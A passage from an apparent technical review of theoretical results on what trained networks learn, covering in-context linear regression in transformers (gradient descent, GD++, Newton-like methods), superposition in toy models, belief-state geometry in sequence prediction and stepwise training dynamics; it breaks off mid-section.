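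The one-layer theorems therefore establish a formula and the weights that produce it, but they can't show that a network runs an iterative algorithm. Adding layers doesn't necessarily settle the question. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a multi-layer network to compute a closed-form solution and finds that its output also approximately matches two steps of gradient descent.

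## In-context learning in deeper, softmax and pretrained transformers

The one-layer theorem gives exact weights because a single linear layer can compute so little. Standard transformers have many layers, with a softmax in each attention layer, and language models learn from text instead of regression prompts. As researchers study models with more of these features, they move from exact derivations to partial results, and then to comparisons with known algorithms.

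### Several linear layers

Ahn and colleagues first restrict each linear layer to changing the y values but not the inputs, which leaves one free matrix per layer. A network of L such layers takes exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent on the examples, so training it amounts to choosing L preconditioners.

For two layers, they found a global optimum, assuming symmetric matrices and inputs with variance 1 in every direction. Some pair of diagonal matrices reaches the lowest possible loss, so the network takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate. The theorem doesn't give the step sizes, but they are easy to calculate in one dimension. As before, let s be the average squared input. Two steps of sizes η₁ and η₂ leave a share (1 − η₁s)(1 − η₂s) of the initial error. With 10 examples, the average square of this share is smallest for step sizes of 0.52 and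 1.15. The expected squared error is then 0.048, compared with 0.167 for the best single step. The two sizes differ because s varies from prompt to prompt. A step of 0.52 removes all the error when s is 1.93, and a step of 1.15 does so when s is 0.87.

The guarantee is weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues assume that the inputs have covariance Σ and the hidden vectors have covariance Σ⁻¹, and they consider networks in which every preconditioner is a multiple of Σ⁻¹. Some of these networks have a loss gradient arbitrarily close to zero, so they are in effect critical points. Ahn and colleagues prove that this loss can have several critical points.

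They therefore trained a three-layer network to see which solution it would reach. The prompts had 20 examples in five dimensions, with variance 1 in three directions and 0.25 and 0.0625 in the other two. From random starting matrices, the loss fell almost to zero and all three matrices came close to multiples of Σ⁻¹, whereas plain gradient descent would correspond to multiples of the identity. With a loss this low, the critical point may well be the global optimum. But the experiment kept the restriction on the weights, so the network had to take three preconditioned gradient steps, and training determined only the preconditioners.

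### GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper linear transformers without that restriction outperformed plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. They traced the advantage to changes in the inputs. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer multiplied every x, including the new input, by I − γS, where S is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples in a prompt and γ is a small number. They named the combination GD++.

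The multiplication helps because gradient descent has to use one step size for all directions. Suppose the average squared inputs in two directions are 4 and 1. The best step size is 0.4, which leaves an error 60% as large in both directions. With γ = 0.1, multiplying by I − γS shrinks the inputs by a factor of 0.6 in the first direction and 0.9 in the second, so the averages become 1.44 and 0.81. The best step size now leaves an error 28% as large in both directions. The new x values can still be used to predict y, because a linear rule still connects them to the y values, and the same rule holds for the new input.

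A fixed preconditioner such as Σ⁻¹ can't do this, because it corrects only for the average prompt. Ten examples in 10 dimensions are spread very unevenly across directions, even if the input distribution has the same variance in every direction, and the unevenness differs from prompt to prompt. GD++ instead computes its correction from the prompt itself.

Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a network that applies the same layer twice. Its predictions agreed almost perfectly with GD++, and so did its weights, since averaging them with hand-built GD++ weights didn't hurt performance. They then trained a network with five layers with separate weights, and tuned GD++'s step size and γ for each layer, 10 numbers in total. The predictions again agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss, so the evidence for five layers comes from the predictions.

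As with the single gradient step, the derivation came after the observation. Ahn and colleagues allowed each layer to change the inputs and showed that GD++, combined with the preconditioner Σ⁻¹, again gives points with a gradient arbitrarily close to zero. A second three-layer experiment, with 10 examples per prompt, ended close to the predicted weights with almost no loss. The step sizes grew from layer to layer, which makes sense because each layer leaves the inputs smaller and more even for the next.

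### Softmax attention

Ahn and colleagues also solved the case of a single nonlinear attention layer that passes each dot product xᵢ · x through a ReLU, and so ignores every example whose input has a negative dot product with the new one. The best weights have the same form as in the linear case, provided that one row of the query-key matrix is zero, but the step size becomes 2n/(n + 2d + 3). With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the step size is 0.96, compared with 0.66 for linear attention, to make up for the ignored examples. The expected squared error is 52% of the error from always predicting 0, compared with 34% for linear attention. A second attention head with reversed signs would remove this disadvantage, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

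Trained softmax layers use the same method. Softmax exponentiates the dot products and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, so every example gets a positive weight and the weights add up to 1. A single head can therefore only average the y values and rescale the result.

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained one softmax layer on prompts with 40 examples in five dimensions, adding noise of variance 0.1 to the y values. From random starting weights, every head learned the same form. Its attention depended only on ω(xᵢ · x), for a single number ω, and its output was the weighted average of the y values times a second number, μ. Layers with two or more heads had positive heads, where ω and μ were both positive, and negative heads, where both were negative. The size of ω was nearly equal across heads, and the μ values added up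 to about zero. Occasionally a head shrank until it had no effect.

For small ω, a positive head gives example i a weight of approximately

(1/n) · (1 + ω(xᵢ − x̄) · x)

where x̄ is the average input in the prompt. In a negative head the sign of ω is reversed, so subtracting one from the other cancels the constant and leaves

prediction ≈ (2ωμ/n) · sum over i of yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) · x

where μ now stands for the total over the positive heads. This is one step of gradient descent with step size 2ωμ, except that the layer first subtracts the average input.

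He and colleagues then looked for the best ω and μ, using an approximate formula for the loss. The best step size is 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/n), where σ² is the variance of the noise. For a single head, which can't cancel the constant, they take the optimum from *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention*, a 2024 analysis that puts ω at 1/√d. With the numbers of their experiment, the formulas compare with the trained layers as follows:

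| | Predicted | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads, step size 2ωμ | 0.879 | 0.887 |
| One head, ω | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| One head, μ | 1.63 | 1.42 |

For two heads, the predicted product of ω and μ is within 1% of the trained value. The theory predicts only the product because the loss keeps falling very slightly as ω shrinks and μ grows, so no finite pair of values is best. Training stopped at ω = 0.127 and μ = 3.50, and He and colleagues note that the stopping point depends on factors such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The prediction for one head is less accurate, perhaps because the formula relies on an approximation for long prompts.

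He and colleagues also trained layers with other functions in place of the exponential. With 1 + Cz, for three values of C, the step size again came to about 0.88. With 1 + tanh z and (1 + Cz)², it was slightly above 1, about 15% more than the formula gives. They count these as the same algorithm. The gap probably arises because the approximation ignores the functions' curvature.

For this experiment, the approximate loss predicts an error, excluding noise, of 0.27 with one head and 0.12 with two, as a share of the error from always answering 0. For very long prompts, the ratio of the one-head error to the two-head error approaches e, or about 2.7. Cui, Ren and colleagues (2024) found a compatible result by exact analysis in *Superiority of Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Linear Regression*. The error falls in proportion to 1/n with one head or several, but the constant is smaller with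 several. In the experiments of He and colleagues, heads beyond the second made no difference because they only divided the same computation among more heads.

Multiple heads do matter when each prompt contains several regression tasks. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves that gradient flow then gives each task its own head, which becomes the best possible single head for that task. He and colleagues say the proof needs a special starting point. In their own experiments, with random starting weights and somewhat more tasks than heads, single heads handled several tasks at once.

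Softmax also handles prompts of a new length better. A linear layer trained on prompts with 40 examples has the factor 1/40 built into its weights, so a prompt with 80 examples makes its predictions about twice as large. Softmax instead divides by a sum over the examples in the prompt. In tests with 10 to 100 examples, the softmax layers' error kept falling as the prompts grew, while the linear layer's error began to rise after 40.

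The softmax derivation is partly reverse engineering, because He and colleagues first saw the pattern of positive and negative heads in trained layers and then optimized over weights with that pattern. They explain from the gradients why training should produce the pattern, but they prove optimality only among weights that already have it, and only for the approximate loss. They also had to look at the weights to identify the layer's algorithm. Gradient descent with and without the subtraction of x̄ had practically the same error in their tests, so they could not have told from the layer's outputs which of the two it used.

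### Full transformers trained on regression

A standard transformer also receives each x and its y as separate items, whereas the constructions so far combine them into one. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate items. Its loss settled at the level that one gradient step achieves, not two. Shortly before the loss reached that level, the first layer's output at each position began to depend on the next item in the prompt. They infer that the first layer copies each y to the position of its x and the second layer takes the gradient step. The network learned this only when its first layer used softmax.

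A network with more layers can take more than one step. Mahankali and colleagues report that Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers with enough capacity learn to match ridge regression, the best predictor for noisy prompts. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) adds that Akyürek and colleagues saw behaviour like gradient descent only in small models. One would expect this if training brings each network close to the best predictor its architecture allows. But matching ridge regression doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. It could take many small gradient steps, use a faster iterative method or invert a matrix directly.

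Ridge regression is also the best predictor only if the hidden vectors come from a normal distribution. Suppose training uses just two hidden vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Given the single example x = (1, 2), y = 1, a predictor that chooses between these two correctly picks (1, 0), while least squares returns (0.2, 0.4), the shortest vector that fits. But least squares does better on a prompt with a new hidden vector such as (1, 1). It needs only two examples to find that vector, while the other predictor still chooses between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

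According to Shen and colleagues, Raventós and colleagues found that the learned algorithm changes abruptly as the variety of training tasks grows. This complicates deriving the algorithm from the training loss. For any finite number of hidden vectors in the training set, the exact minimizer of that loss is the predictor that encodes all of them. If a transformer trained on a finite set behaves like ridge regression, it has not reached that minimizer, and it does better on new tasks as a result.

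Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tried to identify the procedure. They used the 12-layer design of Garg and colleagues, with up to 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions. After training, they froze the network and fitted a separate output layer to the activations of each layer. The resulting predictions improved with depth. They then compared each layer's predictions with the successive iterations of known methods.

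One of these was the iterative Newton method, which approximates the matrix inverse that least squares requires. In one dimension the matrix is a number s, and the method improves a guess m for 1/s by replacing it with m(2 − ms). If ms falls short of 1 by ε, the shortfall after one iteration is ε². A shortfall of ½ becomes ¼, then 1/16, then 1/256, and after the fourth iteration it is about 0.000015. Gradient descent that halved the shortfall at every step would need 15 steps to reach the same shortfall.

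Fu and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. One was the cosine similarity between two methods' errors on the same prompts, which is 1 when the errors are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. They also fitted a weight vector to each method's predictions on many new inputs and compared the vectors' directions. Then, for each layer, they found how many iterations of a method gave the closest match.

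Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the transformer grew exponentially with depth, and some layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps. In a harder test, the inputs had a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the others, and the directions changed with every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could help. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on the easier prompts.

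These results rule out plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but they don't single out Newton's method. BFGS, which also uses curvature, progressed in step with the layers too, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method. GD++ is another candidate. All of these methods build up powers of S, and higher powers allow them to approximate the inverse better. After k gradient steps the highest power is about k, while after k Newton iterations it is 2^(k+1) − 1. A GD++ layer replaces S with S(I − γS)², which triples the highest power, so it also progresses exponentially. Fu and colleagues cite later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method, so the dispute between the gradient-descent and Newton readings is partly about terminology.

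Explicit constructions show which algorithms a transformer can represent, but not which one it learns. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations. A 12-layer transformer could therefore carry out four this way, far fewer than the 21 that the trained network matched, so training must have found something else. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that needs only two layers of linear attention for one step of the matrix inversion. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights that compute the least-squares solution in closed form, using linear attention in which each item attends only to earlier ones.

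Similar error is especially weak evidence that a network has learned a particular algorithm. Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a limited memory. Its error was close to that of five Newton iterations, but it fitted recent examples better than early ones, as a method that learns from one example at a time would. Five Newton iterations fit both equally well.

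Comparing predictions cannot identify the algorithm in the transformer's last layers, because all good methods give the same predictions there. In the earlier layers, it shows how fast the predictions improve but not what the network computes. One could test for a particular algorithm by altering a quantity it would store, such as its current estimate of the inverse, and checking whether the later layers respond as the algorithm requires.

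### Pretrained language models

The networks discussed so far were trained on regression prompts. Language models also learn from examples in a prompt, although they are trained to predict text. Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the examples affect a language model as if it had been fine-tuned on them by gradient descent. This is gradient descent in a much stronger sense than in the regression work, where it acts on a small linear model that exists only in the network's activations.

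*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the evidence of Dai and colleagues, using the same model with 1.3 billion parameters and the same text-classification tasks. The main measure is the cosine similarity between two changes in the output of each attention layer, one from adding examples to the prompt and the other from fine-tuning on them. It averaged 0.09 across five tasks, and a model with random weights, which can't learn in context, scored the same. On a second measure, which compares changes in the attention patterns, the trained model scored higher on average (0.22 against 0.15), but not on every task.

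The original version of the main measure was also misleading because it rescaled the outputs to equal length before subtracting them. Deutch and colleagues show that two unrelated random changes can then have a similarity of ¼.

They also point to a structural mismatch. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's output can depend only on the layers before it, but fine-tuning adjusts a layer according to its effect on all the layers after it. They tried a form of gradient descent that trains each layer separately to predict the answer from its own output. This raised the average similarity on the main measure over six tasks from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

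Shen and colleagues compared outputs instead of activations. They gave the language model LLaMa-7B up to eight examples in the prompt, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples, adjusting either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer. The two methods clearly differed in accuracy and in which words the model assigned the highest probability. When sorting news articles by topic, the model reached 42% accuracy after fine-tuning on eight examples and 69% after fine-tuning on 512, roughly what it achieved with a few examples in the prompt.

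Shen and colleagues also use the order of the examples to argue that in-context learning isn't equivalent to gradient descent. Full-batch gradient descent gives the same result in any order, but LLaMa's predictions changed with the order, and changed more than the predictions of order-sensitive variants of gradient descent did. This rules out an exact equivalence, but not an approximate gradient step distorted by order effects. They concede that the universal equivalence they test may be too strong a claim.

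Two of their other objections are weaker. First, they object that the hand-built weights for a gradient step are almost all zeros, unlike LLaMa's. But a model could represent x and y along rotated directions, and the weights for the same computation would then contain few zeros. Second, they object that the construction divides by the number of examples, which a model has no obvious way to obtain. The softmax layers that He and colleagues trained handle this automatically.

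These tests don't rule out the hypothesis of a small model inside the activations, mainly because they hardly test it. Deutch and colleagues say they are arguing against the stronger claim. Shen and colleagues wanted to test the weaker one too, but they could try only a few guesses about where such a model might be, because searching all the possibilities was infeasible. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected gradient descent to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

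Shen and colleagues suggest that a language model often recognises a task from the examples and then relies on what it learned about that task in pretraining. If so, its problem is more like the case of two known vectors, where the best predictor only has to work out which one applies, than like regression with an unlimited number of possible hidden vectors.

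## Optimal solutions for storing features and for predicting sequences

Arithmetic and regression have explicit formulas as their targets. Researchers have also worked out optimal solutions for two broader tasks: storing many pieces of information in a limited number of dimensions, and predicting the next item in a sequence from the earlier ones. Exact solutions to the storage problem are known only for very small or simplified networks. For prediction, researchers know exactly what the best predictor must keep track of, but this doesn't determine how a transformer would compute it.

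### Two features in one dimension

A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a text is in French, that a network represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more than m features if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small network to study when this happens. It compresses a list x of n features into m numbers, Wx, and then tries to recover the list with the same weights:

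output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. Each feature is usually 0, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Without the ReLU, the best network stores the m most important features and drops the rest. Adding the ReLU can make it better to store features in overlapping directions.

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simplifies it further by making each feature 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With W = (1, 0), the network stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the second, so its average error is p. With W = (1, −1), the hidden number is x₁ − x₂. The ReLU outputs the first feature when this number is positive and the second when it is negative. This fails only when both features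 are present, because they cancel out. That happens with probability p² and gives an error of 2, so the average error is 2p², which is less than p when p is below ½. For p = 0.1, it is 0.02 instead of 0.1.

The comparison is a little unfair to the first network, which could use its bias to output the second feature's average value. That would lower its error to p(1 − p), and W = (1, −1) would then have the lower error only for p below ⅓. But a bias helps the overlapping code too. With the best weight size and bias, the overlapping code's error is 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is again lower than the first network's for every p below ½.

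The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout of x₁ − x₂ can explain only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues calculated exact losses for three candidate solutions: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, and storing both in opposite directions. They varied how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered, and the best candidate changed at roughly the same values as the trained networks' solutions did. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the case without biases exactly and found an optimum missing from their list. When both features are common and important, the best weights are both about 0.71, so the network outputs the average of the two features for each. Unlike the certificates of Morwani and colleagues, a comparison of plausible candidates can miss the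 best solution.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Three features fit into a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, it contributes −½ of its value to each of the other two outputs. The ReLU removes these negative contributions, so the network recovers any single feature exactly. But if all three are active with equal values, their directions add up to zero, and no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

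Elhage and colleagues found such shapes when they trained networks to store 400 equally important, independent features in 30 dimensions. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature takes up, which later work calls its capacity:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / sum over j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum includes j = i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or ⅔. As the researchers varied how rare the features were, the capacities clustered at a few fractions: ½ for pairs in opposite directions, ⅔ for triangles, ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅖ for pentagons and ⅜ for square antiprisms, which have eight corners in three dimensions.

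Elhage and colleagues explained the shapes after seeing them. If features are so rare that at most one is active at a time, the loss penalizes positive overlaps between directions but not negative ones. Minimizing this loss resembles the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimize their repulsion. The analogy makes regular shapes plausible but doesn't establish which shape is best at a given sparsity. They suspected that the shapes were partly specific to their toy network.

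In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula for the loss when exactly one feature is active at a time. For two hidden dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss if their size and biases have the right values. With six features, a pentagon that leaves out the sixth has a loss of 0.069, or 0.062 if the bias supplies the missing feature's average. A hexagon that stores all six has a loss of 0.048.

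Training doesn't reliably reach the better shape. Chen and colleagues saw runs settle at the loss values of their critical points, including the pentagon, but never saw one move from a pentagon to a hexagon. Elhage and colleagues also found two-dimensional networks hard to train, so they fitted each one several times and used the run with the lowest loss for their cleanest pictures.

### Dividing up capacity

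The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied how the best network would divide this limited capacity among features. If extra capacity never raises the loss and the network can realize any allocation within the limit, a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature that gets a fraction of a dimension. A feature whose extra capacity would help less gets none, and one whose extra capacity would still help more at full capacity gets a dimension of its own.

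To get exact numbers, they switched to squared neurons and a different task. The network must output the sum of vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, but it has fewer neurons than there are features. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(k − 1) · sum over i of (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 · sum over i ≠ j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first part penalizes storing a feature at the wrong strength, and the second penalizes overlap. The number k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of an input, which is larger for rarer features. If an input is nonzero with probability p and then uniformly distributed around 0, k is 9/(5p). The best allocation is

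Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3), cut off at 0 and 1

where λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. This applies when k is above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. At or below 3, sharing a dimension brings no benefit, and the most important features can simply take one neuron each.

Suppose there are two neurons and four features with importances 2, 1, 1 and 0.2, each nonzero a fifth of the time. Then k = 9 and λ = 1.6, and the capacities are 1, ½, ½ and 0. The most important feature has a dimension to itself, the next two share one, and the network does not store the last. The loss on the two middle features is 3.2 when they share a dimension, but would be 8 if the network dropped one of them. At k = 3, the loss would be 2 either way.

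Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with six features and three neurons, varying the features' rarity and importance, and the capacities followed the predicted pattern. Networks with ReLU and another common activation behaved similarly. But Elhage and colleagues had already described the general pattern, in which some features get a whole dimension each, some share dimensions and some get none, so only its exact form in the quadratic model was new.

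The allocation also doesn't determine how the directions are arranged. In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large group in which any two may overlap. In the network of Elhage and colleagues, they instead form small groups, such as pairs and triangles, with each group at right angles to the others. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that small groups allow the lengths of that network's weight vectors to vary more freely, which has no benefit in the quadratic model. As with modular addition, changing the architecture changes only part of the prediction.

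### Correlated features

Most of these calculations assume that features occur independently, which is rarely true of real data. Elhage and colleagues tried correlated features and found that networks put them at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. With even less room, they merged the features into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

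*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that overlap between correlated features can be useful. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, evidence for one is evidence for the other, and a network can use this by giving them similar directions.

Without a ReLU, the exact optimum is principal component analysis, which keeps the m directions in which the data vary most. Prieto and colleagues point out that the squared weights of this solution add up to only m, compared with about d for a network that stores d features at full strength and filters out the overlaps with a ReLU. Narrow layers and weight decay should therefore push ReLU networks towards the linear solution.

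They tested this numerically on 12 features whose correlations run in a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the trained ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear optimum does. With six to ten dimensions, it paired features in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension.

They then trained networks to store which of 10,000 common words occur in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and a linear readout recovered them, explaining 98% of their variance.

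Both ways of handling overlap can operate in one network, even for one word. The network recovered "Beatles" poorly when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained it. When similar words occurred without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal. Prieto and colleagues have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

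Correlations also help determine which features end up next to each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the overlaps between features across ten networks that differ only in their random seed. The overlaps in different networks had a correlation of only about 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but between 0.80 and 0.92 when all the inputs were correlated. The low correlation is expected because identical, independent features are interchangeable, so the optimal solution can determine the shape the features form without determining which feature is at which corner.

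Circles can form in a network's activations even when the inputs aren't correlated, as they do in the embedding of a network trained on modular addition. Prieto and colleagues attribute these circles to the task, which requires the network to represent the cosine and sine of each number. They say that telling whether a circle comes from the task or from correlated inputs remains an open problem in more complex networks.

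Feature storage has a mixed record on the four questions. The predicted behaviour and form of the directions agree with many trained networks. Only the quadratic model has a formula for the number of features that share a dimension. In other models, that number comes from training or from comparing candidates. The fourth question hardly arises because the architecture can only compress the features, read them back and apply a ReLU. The predictions are much harder to test in language models because, as Shi and colleagues note, nobody has a list of the features such a model stores.

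### Beliefs about a hidden state

For sequence prediction, the derivation starts from the data instead of the network. A hidden Markov model is a process with a few hidden states. At each step it moves to a state at random and emits a token, with probabilities that depend on the states. An observer who sees only the tokens can predict them best by keeping track of the probability of each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, and Bayes' rule updates it after every token:

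new belief = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of numbers, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting the token x.

Suppose there are three states and three tokens, A, B and C. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the new state's own token with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. An observer starts with the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and seeing an A changes it to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The process may change state before the next token, so the belief becomes (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). A second A then changes it to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a B would change it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

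Each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, a process in this family, the beliefs after all possible token sequences form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that this fractal would appear inside a transformer trained only to predict the next token. Unlike the wave algorithm and the gradient step, this structure was predicted before anyone looked for it.

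They recorded the transformer's 64 activations after its last layer for every input sequence, then used linear regression to find the plane in this 64-dimensional space that best matched the beliefs. The points in that plane closely reproduced the fractal. Regression can find spurious patterns in that many dimensions, so they ran several checks. A fit to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The match also improved during training as the loss fell.

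In Mess3, different beliefs lead to different predictions for the next token, so any good predictor has to distinguish them. For a more demanding test, the researchers added a process that repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its five hidden states, and many of them give the same probabilities for the next bit but different probabilities for later bits.

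The transformer also represented these beliefs differently. The distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between their representations, while the differences in next-bit probabilities explained only 31%. No single layer contained this geometry, which appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. They had expected that the last layer might lose it, since that layer needs only enough information to predict the next bit.

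The theory proves less than the experiments found. The best predictor must preserve every difference between pasts that lead to different futures, but the supporting theorem concerns recurrent networks, which carry all their information forward in a single state. For transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens, the theorem only motivates a hypothesis. It also doesn't require a linear representation of beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the bit task perfectly without one. Optimal prediction alone therefore doesn't explain why trained networks represent beliefs linearly.

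The experiments used at most five hidden states and three tokens. Modeling natural language would need far more states than a transformer has dimensions, so Shai and colleagues expect that a language model could represent beliefs about those states only in compressed form.

### How attention changes the update

Shai and colleagues found beliefs in the activations but didn't test for a circuit that updates them, so their finding doesn't show how the transformer computes them. The exact rule for updating beliefs processes tokens one after another, and each token's effect depends on the belief before it. An attention layer instead processes all positions in parallel and adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token.

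*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the update under this restriction. The update starts from the average belief and adds a correction for each token, calculated as if that token were the only one the observer had seen. For Mess3, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x for every step since the token appeared, where x is the probability of moving to a particular other state. In the example x is 0.15, so the factor is 0.55. An A that has just appeared adds (0.27, −0.13, −0.13) to the average belief, and one step later it adds only (0.15, −0.07, −0.07).

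The sum of these corrections is close to the exact belief for short sequences but overshoots for long runs of the same token:

| Tokens seen | Exact belief | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| A long run of A | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 |

The sum isn't a probability, because it could exceed 1 if the states lasted longer. If x were 0.05, for example, a long run of A would bring the first number to about 2.1.

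Piotrowski and colleagues compared this formula with a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 with the same probabilities as in the example. The weight its attention head gave a token depended almost entirely on distance and fell off at nearly the predicted rate. The vectors the head added for the three tokens pointed to the corners of a triangle, close to their predicted positions. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that clearly differed from the exact beliefs. The ordinary neurons that follow attention then made it closely match the exact belief geometry.

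The theory also implies that a single attention head can't handle x above ⅓. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the correction from a token changes sign at every step, but attention weights can't be negative. Piotrowski and colleagues report that several heads together produce the alternating pattern.

This prediction is less clearly a forecast than the belief fractal is. The researchers found the unexpected fractal after the attention step, examined the head that produced it, and then explained both with the formula. They derived the formula by restricting Bayes' rule to what attention can compute, not by solving for the lowest-loss weights. The constrained update is a well-supported account of how one architecture approximates the exact belief, which is the proven optimum for any predictor.

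Together, the two studies answer the first and fourth questions fairly well for Mess3. The transformer predicts nearly as well as possible, and the attention step works as the formula describes, although the formula doesn't cover how the later neurons correct the result. The second and third questions apply only loosely, because the theory is about directions in the activations and doesn't cover individual neurons or how many there should be.

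## What the course of training adds to the optimum

An optimum describes a network that has finished training, and it usually leaves some details undetermined. The maximum-margin theorem for modular addition requires every frequency to appear, but it doesn't determine which neuron gets which frequency, or which frequency appears first. The transformers trained by Nanda and colleagues learned a different set of frequencies from each random start. A description of the best weights can't predict that set, because the set depends on the initial weights.

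When training stops also matters, because real runs end long before the direction of the weights converges. Several research groups have therefore tried to follow the weights from the first step of training, but so far they can do this only in simple cases, mostly networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights.

### Dormant and active neurons

When all the weights start near zero, the loss often falls in steps, with long plateaus between sudden drops. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) explains these steps by dividing the neurons into active ones, which have sizeable weights and produce the network's output, and dormant ones, whose weights are so small that they contribute almost nothing to it.

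On a plateau, the active neurons have already reduced the loss as far as they can. An error remains on each input, equal to the target minus the output. A dormant neuron's utility is the average dot product of its own output with this error, so it is high if the neuron would help to correct the error. Gradient descent turns each dormant neuron towards a direction of higher utility and also makes it grow. For a neuron of degree 3 with size s and utility U, the growth follows

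ds/dt = 3U · s²

If U is constant, a neuron that starts at size s₀ reaches size 1 after a time of (1/s₀ − 1)/(3U). Most of this time passes while the neuron is still tiny, so its direction can change a lot before it affects the output. It then grows rapidly and the loss drops. The active neurons, including this one, reduce the loss together until it levels off again. This changes the error, and the process repeats with the remaining dormant neurons.

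### Frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5

Kunin and colleagues applied this to squared neurons that add modulo 20. The network receives two copies of a fixed list of 20 values, one shifted by a places for the first number and the other by b places for the second, rather than one-hot vectors. It must output the same list shifted by a + b places, and the loss is half the squared error. The list is a sum of cosine waves of frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with heights 1, ½ and ¼, which gives Fourier coefficients of size 10, 5 and 2.5.

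The highest utility that a neuron can have at a given frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength, because the strength enters once through each input and once through the target. Halving the strength therefore makes the wait eight times as long. Each frequency also accounts for a known part of the loss, namely its squared strength divided by 20:

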